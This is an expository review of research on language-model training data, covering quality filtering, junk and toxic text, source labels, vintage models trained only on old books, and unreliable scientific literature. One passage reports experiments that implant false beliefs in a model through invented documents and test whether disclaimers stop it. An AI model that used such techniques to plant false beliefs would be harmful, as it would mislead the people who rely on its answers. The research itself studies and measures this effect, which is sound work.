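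Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far such ratings depend on style. They asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three filters. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Between 5% and 7% of the pages had originally scored 2 or less but passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting. The large model's own ratings may also be generous. Students scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did, but the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

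Classifier scores have a similar weakness. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text filtered more and more strictly, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the "good" documents. The classifier had favoured the good documents least like the ordinary web, and those documents happened to resemble the test questions. The researchers also reasoned that if the score measured real quality, training on high-scoring text should help a model even with low-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They found no such benefit and concluded that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

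### When keeping everything works better

Filtering can still produce better models. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens of web text. Models trained on text that a language model had scored highly did better on eight standard tasks than models trained on a random selection.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough computing power. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five filters. The loosest, which required at least two common English words such as "the", kept half the text, and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with none. But models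 with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted new text best when trained on the whole sample.

Differences in compute can explain why the two studies disagree. A developer with only enough compute to train on part of the available text benefits from choosing the best part, but one who has run out of new text does worse by discarding any. Larger collections also require much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to reach that point, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that it would take around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs. Filtering should remain worthwhile for some time.

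They also deliberately added junk, including random strings of letters and real web pages with the words shuffled. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when shuffled pages outnumbered normal ones two to one. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" near "Paris", so it contains some information.

Large models may tolerate junk because they have enough capacity to process it separately from ordinary text. Mohri and colleagues proved that this works in a simple linear model that can perfectly distinguish the kinds of input it receives. In their tests with shuffled pages, the benefit of the extra pages vanished at the first word of a document, where a model cannot yet tell whether the rest is in order.

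Random noise is easy to recognise. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that it raised a model's loss by far less than its share of the text, but they warn that it can still harm performance on particular tasks. False claims are harder to pick out because they appear in normal sentences. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages contained that claim. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that models can cope with low or moderate noise in worked reasoning, but that factual errors in training text reappear in their answers.

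Mohri and colleagues argue that the web contains relatively little bad text. For four exam subjects, they searched for pages relevant to each question and had GPT-5 mini judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the official answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In all four subjects, supporting pages were at least twelve times as common as contradicting ones. This is reassuring for subjects with reliable textbooks, but the check depends on the official answer being right. In 1950, it would have counted a page correctly reporting 46 human chromosomes as a contradiction, because the accepted number was 48.

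### Junk posts and toxic forums

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found much more harm from bad text than Mohri and colleagues did. They took four finished chat models, continued pretraining them on posts from Twitter (now X), and then briefly trained each to follow instructions.

They defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Under the second, a language model picked out posts with superficial content or attention-seeking style, such as clickbait, exaggerated claims and conspiracy theories. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on difficult school science questions when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy before the extra training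 was 77.2%.

| Share of junk in the extra training | Junk defined by engagement | Junk defined by content and style |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

When junk was defined by content and style, accuracy fell only if all the posts were junk, so replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to prevent the decline. The results were worse when junk was defined by engagement, but they are harder to interpret because even the comparison posts lowered accuracy by five points. The most common failure was skipping steps of reasoning, which a model might learn from short posts whatever their content. But Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity was a better indicator of the overall damage than its length. Further training on clean text and instructions repaired only part of the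 damage.

Mohri and colleagues mixed the junk with ordinary text from the beginning of training and mostly measured how well the model predicted text. Xing and colleagues added it at the end, sometimes with nothing else, and tested reasoning. Any of these differences could contribute to the conflict between their results, but neither study tests them separately. Model size doesn't explain the conflict, since Llama 3 8B, which Xing and colleagues used, is larger than any model Mohri and colleagues trained.

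Some bad text can even make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. A model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, and one with 10% of its text from 4chan scored 49.5.

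The researchers then found the model's internal signals for toxicity and steered its activations away from them as it generated text. Mild steering lowered the clean model's toxicity score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, with almost the same small loss of general language ability. Training on human-style preferences also worked better on the 4chan model, lowering its score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, so the researchers could suppress it with less effect on everything else. The benefit for steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

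By the same reasoning, removing every bad argument from a philosophical corpus could leave a model worse at recognising bad arguments. But Li, Chen and colleagues studied only toxicity, which a reader can usually identify from the words alone, and they had labelled examples of it to guide the correction. Correcting a model's arguments in the same way would require someone to label the bad ones.

### Keeping bad text but marking it

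Developers can label doubtful text instead of deleting it and let the model learn what the label means. Li, Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, which labels each post as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it and later prompts the model with "This is a non-toxic post". Toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

Labels can also identify a document's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address at the top of its text, then left the addresses out in a final phase of training so that the model could work without them. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with these addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while tags for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. Experiments with scrambled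 addresses suggest that the addresses help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a short prompt.

*Introspective X Training* (2026) had more success with quality labels. In its experiments, labelling all the text worked better than discarding the lower-rated part. The filtered versions had labels too, so this comparison mainly shows the value of keeping the lower-rated text, which agrees with Mohri and colleagues.

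*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model believes a trusted source more readily, which none of these earlier experiments did. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two random strings. Statements with one string were always true and those with the other were always false, which the model could learn from separate questions and answers about the same aliases. When the researchers then trained it on new statements without any questions, it absorbed more from those with the reliable string.

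The effect was small. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. On one test, the model learned even more from statements with a string it had never seen, and the researchers could not explain why. Their result also relied on the questions and answers to show the model which string to trust, and an unsettled field could not supply them.

Explicit warnings in training documents may not stop a model from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues taught a model 24 false claims through invented documents, and tried adding a disclaimer to every document saying that it was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both disclaimers weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model learned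 the documents' contents even though it could easily tell, when asked, that they were untrustworthy.

The researchers did succeed with one method, which was to train the model on conversations in which an instruction listed the false claims and told it to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the model no longer repeated the claims. Perhaps it had learned to treat them as part of a role, whereas nothing in the documents with disclaimers made its predictions depend on whether it believed the claims.

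Correcting a document before training seems safer than attaching a warning to it. Tian and Rizoiu compared models trained on the misleading bushfire posts, on corrected versions and on neutral text. After training on the misleading posts, the models asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. The researchers could correct the posts because the police record showed what was wrong in them.

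Models sometimes disregard warnings even when these are in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a prediction from a source described as right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance with four options. Their answers shifted substantially towards the prediction, even when the source was described as right 0% of the time, which should have ruled that option out. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models' answers favored the more credible of two conflicting sources, but repeating a claim could reverse this. Both studies concern text in a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

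### Who could filter an unsettled field

Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 20 are sound. A filter keeps 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones, which might be respectable where experts disagree. That leaves 16 sound papers and 32 unsound ones, so the share of sound papers rises only from 20% to 33%.

The general formula, which follows from a result by Mohri and colleagues, is

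new share = P / (P + (1 − P) × u/s),

where P is the original share of sound papers, s is the fraction of sound papers that pass and u is the fraction of unsound ones that do. Filtering helps only if u is smaller than s. For sound papers to make up 90% of what remains, a filter that passes 80% of them could let through only about 2% of the unsound ones. Adding a second filter, equally good and with independent errors, would raise the share to 50% but leave only about 13 of the original 20 sound papers. If the two filters made the same mistakes, the second would achieve nothing.

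Raising the share of sound papers from 20% to 33% matters more or less depending on how the errors are distributed. If the unsound papers are split evenly among four wrong answers, each wrong answer starts with 20% of the papers, the same as the right one. After filtering, each has about 17%, and a model at low temperature would give the right answer. If the unsound papers all share one wrong answer, that answer still outnumbers the right one two to one after filtering. A mediocre filter therefore helps most when errors are scattered, but a model can often overcome scattered errors without a filter.

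Someone also has to decide which papers are sound. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small language models, selects good examples partly on the principle that they should improve a model's performance. Measuring that improvement requires tests with known answers. A language model used as the judge would have been trained on the same literature it is supposed to clean, and human experts would tend to approve papers from their own school of thought.

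The easiest standard for filtering papers is agreement with accepted opinion, but it fails when accepted opinion is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are sound, that these are the ones that dissent, and that the filter keeps 10% of them and 90% of the rest. Two sound papers and 72 unsound ones remain, so the sound share falls from 20% to under 3%. A model trained on the remaining papers would have almost no evidence that anyone had disagreed.

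Scientific journals have made the mistake of rejecting correct ideas. In 1963 most geologists in North America believed that the continents had never moved. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, realised that magnetic stripes on the ocean floor could record the floor spreading outwards from undersea ridges. As new rock cooled, it preserved the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which had reversed many times. *Nature* turned down his paper for lack of space. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* then rejected it after a reviewer called the idea suitable for cocktail parties but not for serious publication. The stripes are now one of the main pieces of evidence for plate tectonics.

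Geologists didn't lose the idea, because Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews had reached it independently and *Nature* published their paper that September. Different journals and editors make different mistakes, so a paper that one rejects may appear elsewhere. A developer who applies one filter to a whole corpus removes that protection, and a filter based on the prevailing opinion in 1963 would probably have discarded both papers.

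## Models trained only on old books

Text printed before 1900 contains many theories that scientists later rejected, and we know what replaced them. Researchers can use such text to test whether a model can overcome an error found throughout its training text. They train a vintage model, a language model whose training text stops at a chosen historical date, and see whether it can make a discovery that came later.

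Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1900 is no substitute for training a model only on old books. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally linked to the question. For example, a modern model playing an investor in the summer of 1929 might sell its shares because it knows about the coming crash, without ever mentioning it.

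### The 1911 test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld had already suggested a test of this kind in *The Einstein Test* (2025).

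In 1911 nearly all physicists accepted Newton's theory of gravity, but there were two signs that something was wrong with it. Mercury's orbit rotates about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than the theory predicts. Astronomers had known this since 1859, and some blamed an undiscovered planet. The theory also conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A model trained on the writing of that time would have to give these problems more weight than most of its sources did. This should be possible, since Krestnikov's small models preferred the correct rule more often when their training text also contained checks that the false rule failed.

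The test is easier than it sounds because training text up to 1911 could include two of Einstein's papers on the central idea of general relativity, now called the equivalence principle. He published the idea in 1907. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space feels the same pull towards the floor as someone in a lift standing on Earth, and no experiment inside a small lift could show which one they were in. In 1911 Einstein used this idea to argue that gravity bends light. A model would still have to find the mathematics that turns the principle into a theory of curved space and time, which took Einstein four more years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

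The best-known argument that language models would fail is in Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026), which distinguishes three steps in science. Induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction proposes a new explanation. According to Zahavy, a modern language model could plausibly do the deduction given Einstein's assumptions, but it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions, because there were too few observations to reach them by induction and assumptions can't be deduced. However, Einstein had made the main jump by 1907, before the cutoff in Hassabis's test, so a model could pass the test without refuting Zahavy. A cutoff of 1906 would test the disagreement better.

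Zahavy suggests that models need something like sensory experience to come up with new theories, and proposes systems that can simulate physical situations. Einstein did start his work on general relativity by imagining a falling person. However, Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly, conflicts with special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. Both theories were written down, so finding the conflict requires no senses.

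### GPT-1900

For a 2026 project called Machina Mirabilis, independent AI researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. This earlier cutoff excludes special relativity and quantum theory as well as general relativity.

Before post-training, the model favoured classical concepts over the ones that replaced them, and extra training on old physics texts strengthened this preference. As with the 48 chromosomes, both results are expected from pretraining on old texts. A good physicist in 1899 would also have favoured classical concepts, so neither result shows that the model reasons badly. How the model handles observations that classical physics cannot explain is a better test of its reasoning.

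Hla trained it on such observations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, these included the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. After some training on example answers, the model wrote explanations of the observations, and a modern language model scored them. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to write the kinds of explanation that scored well.

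In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, brighter light should knock them out with more energy. In fact it releases more electrons, but each has no more energy than before, and only a change of colour affects that. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. An electron needs an amount of energy W to escape the metal, so the most it can have left is

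E = hν − W.

For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and leaves the electron with up to 0.8. A packet of red light carries about 1.8, so red light releases no electrons from sodium at ordinary brightness.

Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets, but it doesn't explain the photoelectric effect because it doesn't link the light's energy to its colour. The model could also have borrowed the answer from text written before 1900. The physicist George Stokes proposed in the 1890s that X-rays consist of many independent pulses, and Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier.

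Hla also gave the model the thought experiment of the accelerating lift, which supplies much of what Zahavy calls the jump, but the model still mostly failed. Zhang Jiaxin reports that it wrote plausible-sounding physics but usually imitated phrases from its sources without grasping how the phenomena were connected. Its few good answers are best treated as hints of what a larger model might do.

Even those answers are hard to interpret because of how GPT-1900 was trained. The scores used in training came from a model with knowledge of modern physics, and they could have guided GPT-1900 towards modern answers. One score carries little information, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no verdicts are enough to pick out one explanation from 1,024. The training also rewarded GPT-1900 for explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails, so it could have learned to produce such explanations for any observation.

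The prompts also helped. Heinrich Hertz discovered the photoelectric effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard did not publish the crucial finding about brightness until 1902. Anyone testing a model with a cutoff of 1900 therefore has to tell it the finding, which also reveals which of thousands of puzzling observations matters, something physicists at the time had to work out for themselves.

The model card gives a physics score of 0.58 for one version, which Hla saved at the training step where the score peaked. A score picked as the highest of many tends to overstate how well the model would do on a new test.

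### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

The larger model talkie allows a better comparison. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training this 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation, so the main difference between the two models was their training text.

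On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Some of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from scanning errors and differences in the subjects the two collections cover. If so, a record full of outdated science did little harm to the model's general abilities. But the tests don't show how talkie reasons about the mistaken theories in its sources.

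A cutoff of 1930 is too late to repeat Hla's tests, because talkie's sources already discuss relativity and quantum mechanics. Levine and colleagues instead suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or the abstract computing machines that Alan Turing described in 1936.

Researchers have tested whether vintage models can learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short Python programs, then gave them new problems with 100 attempts at each. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or slightly changed versions of the examples.

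In the most interesting solution, a vintage model was given a program that encodes a message by replacing each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the example with small changes could also have found the solution within 100 attempts.

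Luo, Shinnick and colleagues later built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Their paper *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several vintage models on two sets of school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
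| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

These results are from the models before post-training, and some questions probably assume modern knowledge. Still, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions before its physics training. A model that does poorly on school science would be unlikely to discover quantum theory whatever its sources contained, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence about whether language models can overcome an error their sources share.

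Vintage models also do surprisingly poorly on questions about their own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. The version of talkie without post-training was the best at assigning high probabilities to authentic period answers. But when the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6% on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model can't identify an anomaly that it never learned from its sources, and talkie seems to have learned much less about the past than the best modern models.

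### Too little text, badly scanned

Vintage models are small partly because there isn't enough old text to train larger ones. A common rule is that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. The talkie corpus has exactly 20, TypewriterLM's has about 7.5, and GPT-1900's has fewer than 7. Luo and colleagues made up for the shortage by training on their 54 billion tokens about 2.6 times.

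Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In April 2026 they were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 cutoff, which makes it harder to run Hassabis's test at a large enough scale to be informative.

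Very little of the training text is science. About 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from a collection of Harvard Library books. Some of those books are scientific, but the Royal Society's papers make up only 0.13% of the total. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were also trained mainly on English text, although Planck and Einstein published their main discoveries in German.

Scanning errors reduce what a model can learn from surviving text. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of printed pages into text, often misreads old type and joins columns in the wrong order. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional OCR text as from human transcriptions, so the token count of a collection of scanned books considerably overstates how much a model can learn from it.

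*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured such errors in a collection of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. In passages legible enough to correct by hand, only 0.68% of characters were wrong. But 45% of the sampled passages were too corrupted to correct, so an average error rate for the legible text leaves out most of the damage.

These errors probably matter more for physics than for fiction. A reader can usually work out a misspelled word from its context but may have no way to detect a misread exponent or decimal point. Kocur's cleaning program also removed lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines held 52% of the digits in the text. In a scientific journal, such a rule would delete many of the tables of measurements from which a model might have learned that a theory was wrong.

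Newer transcription systems built on language models could reduce the errors, but they can insert modern facts into old text. Levine and colleagues avoided them for this reason and are developing an OCR system for historical documents.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932. It also listed laws from his first term, though it dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. Text from after its 1930 cutoff had evidently got into its training data. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If it described a discovery from 1932, researchers would have to check whether it had worked the discovery out or learned it from leaked text.

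Later knowledge usually gets into the training data through new editions, introductions, library notes and wrong catalogue dates. Kocur checked nearly 4,000 documents whose catalogue dates placed them before 1919 and found that 13 were lending-collection scans of modern editions still in copyright. Searching for modern words can also miss later texts, because a recent translation of an old novel may contain none. The training text still included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

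Kocur estimates that later text from one of the two sources made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Even 0.04% of talkie's larger corpus would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books. One popular introduction to relativity among them could spoil the 1911 test.

Researchers check for leaks by measuring how much a model's predictions suffer on descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues express this "surprisingness" in bits per byte:

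bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

A model's surprise at an event can be measured in bits per byte of the event's description. A 100-byte description with a total loss of 69.3 nats scores 1 bit per byte. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, vintage models scored higher on events after their training cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's score stayed fairly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie. So the cutoffs work on average, but an average can't rule out that a particular discovery leaked into the training data.

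Post-training can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts, but Luo and colleagues argue that feedback from a modern AI system inevitably brings in modern language and habits. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues took each answer from a document published before 1914. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in the source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote questions for the remaining answers. A modern model helped select the final question-and-answer pairs, so its preferences may have influenced the data, but it could not add a modern word to an answer.

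This method limits leaks but doesn't teach a model to reason about contradictions. Hla tried to teach that with a method that needed a judge. A judge could score whether an explanation fits the observations without checking whether it matches modern physics, but if the judge has learned the right answer, that may still influence its scores.

### What a clean test would need

An opinion article also called *The Einstein Test* proposes that developers submit their system's design and training method before they know what it will have to discover. A committee of experts would then choose a past breakthrough and supply a dataset containing all the knowledge available before it and nothing later. Because the developers would not know the target, they could not choose prompts or rewards that lead the model towards it.

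The committee's choice of discovery would affect how hard the test is. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that scientists can absorb small discrepancies by adjusting a theory, but that an unbounded contradiction forces them to adopt new axioms. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which is plainly false. Mercury's orbit differed from the predicted one by a tiny amount that an unseen planet might have explained. A model might therefore find quantum theory but miss general relativity. Testing several discoveries of both kinds would be more informative than testing one.

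The test also needs controls. Researchers could train a second model the same way on text up to a few years after the discovery. If that model could not explain the discovery either, the first model's failure would show only that both were too weak. Researchers could also mix in observations that the old theory explains well, to see whether the model declares the theory wrong every time. They should publish all of a model's answers or a random sample of them, because a few striking answers could be luck.

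Artificial worlds can avoid both leaks and the shortage of text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests inventing worlds with hidden laws and asking AI systems to find simple theories of them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues similarly tested a model trained on the orbits of simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model learned some of the patterns in their motion. But it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. A model can evidently predict observations without finding the law behind them.

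That was a specialised model, and the largest general models can do much more. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the solution introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined existing mathematical ideas. Nobody can train a model that strong with a 1911 cutoff using the text now available, so Hassabis's test can't be given to the models most likely to pass it.

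An easier test would be to have a vintage model judge an existing dispute. By 1930 Alfred Wegener had argued for nearly two decades that the continents move, citing matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists in the English-speaking world rejected the idea, partly because Wegener had no convincing account of what could move a continent. Researchers could compare the probability talkie gives to continental drift with the share of its sources that supported the idea. If the probability were much higher than the share, and the researchers had ruled out leaks, that would suggest talkie had weighed the evidence differently from most of its sources.

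## Sciences whose published findings often fail to replicate

We can judge old theories with hindsight. To check recent findings, researchers can repeat a study with new data and see whether the result holds, which is called replication. About half of the social science findings they have tested this way did not replicate. Models trained on social science journals have therefore learned from a very unreliable record, though researchers can partly measure its errors.

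### How honest research produces false findings

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Researchers who test a false hypothesis therefore get a significant result about one time in twenty. If the hypothesis is true, their chance of getting a significant result is called the study's power, which is low in small studies.

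Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities to work out what share of a field's positive findings are true. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that the field tests, α is the significance threshold and 1 − β is the power, then

share true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

Suppose a field tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, so R is 1/10. With 50% power, its studies detect 50 of the true ones. At a 5% significance threshold, they also produce 50 false positives, so only half of the positive findings are true. With 20% power, they detect 20 true ones and still produce 50 false positives, so only about 29% of the positive findings are true.

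Competition can further lower the share of positive findings that are true. If ten teams independently test each hypothesis with 50% power, nearly all the true hypotheses will produce a significant result for at least one team, but so will about 40% of the false ones, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. If journals publish only the positive results, just 20% of the effects they report are real, even though every team followed the rules. Ioannidis also modelled bias, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. If bias turns 10% of the negative results into positive ones, the original example with 50% power yields 55 true findings and 145 false ones.

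Early genetics had an even lower R. In one of Ioannidis's examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia when only ten have one. With 60% power, they would find six real links and about 5,000 false ones. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases that had each been studied at least three times. Only six replicated consistently. The paper also shows that findings are much more likely to be true if they replicate. If researchers repeat all 100 positive findings from the first example, about 25 of the true ones and 2.5 of the false ones come out positive again, so 91% of the findings that pass both tests are true.

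The arithmetic in Ioannidis's model is sound, but the claim that most published research findings are false depends on numbers that nobody knows for most fields. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. They objected that the model limits how much evidence any study can provide, which makes the argument partly circular. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that other critics consider the model's assumptions too pessimistic and object to sorting effects into true and false.

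For a model learning from such a literature, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If journals published every result, estimates that were too high and too low would roughly cancel out, like the random labels on handwritten digits. Publishing only significant results removes most of the low ones. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers compare two groups of 50 people. Their estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so it must exceed about 0.39 to be significant. Almost every published estimate will be about double the true effect or more, and averaging a hundred of them will not remove the exaggeration.

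As an extreme case, Ioannidis imagines a field with nothing to discover, whose papers link 60 nutrients to a cancer that diet doesn't affect. The reported effect sizes then measure only the field's bias, and a model trained on those papers would learn that bias accurately.

### How often findings replicate

The largest recent body of evidence comes from SCORE, a project funded by the US military research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes the project's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. 49% of the papers replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across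 six disciplines, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

Earlier projects had similar results. According to The New York Times (2026), 39 of 100 psychology papers replicated in one project, and fewer than half of the results held up in another that repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. The new study may differ in some way that matters, or miss a real effect by chance. SCORE's replications typically had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the original, but less if the original estimate was too high. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures. Replication therefore gives researchers only a rough guide to which findings are true.

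SCORE's researchers also examined all the claims in a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 90% of them had significant results. A model would therefore be well calibrated if it were 90% confident that the next paper would report a significant result, but it should be only about 50% confident that the result would replicate. Pretraining on journals rewards a model for learning how often papers report significant results, but the model can learn how often those results replicate only from replication reports, criticism and other signs of weakness in the text. So good predictions of what papers will report are weak evidence that a model knows which findings are true.

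### Predicting what neuroscientists will report

BrainBench, which tests whether models can predict results in neuroscience, measures the first of these abilities. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, started with abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote 200 altered versions that changed the results but kept the background and methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases".

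The models and 171 human experts had to pick the original from each pair. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per token.

The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised human accuracy to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience raised one model's accuracy by three percentage points.

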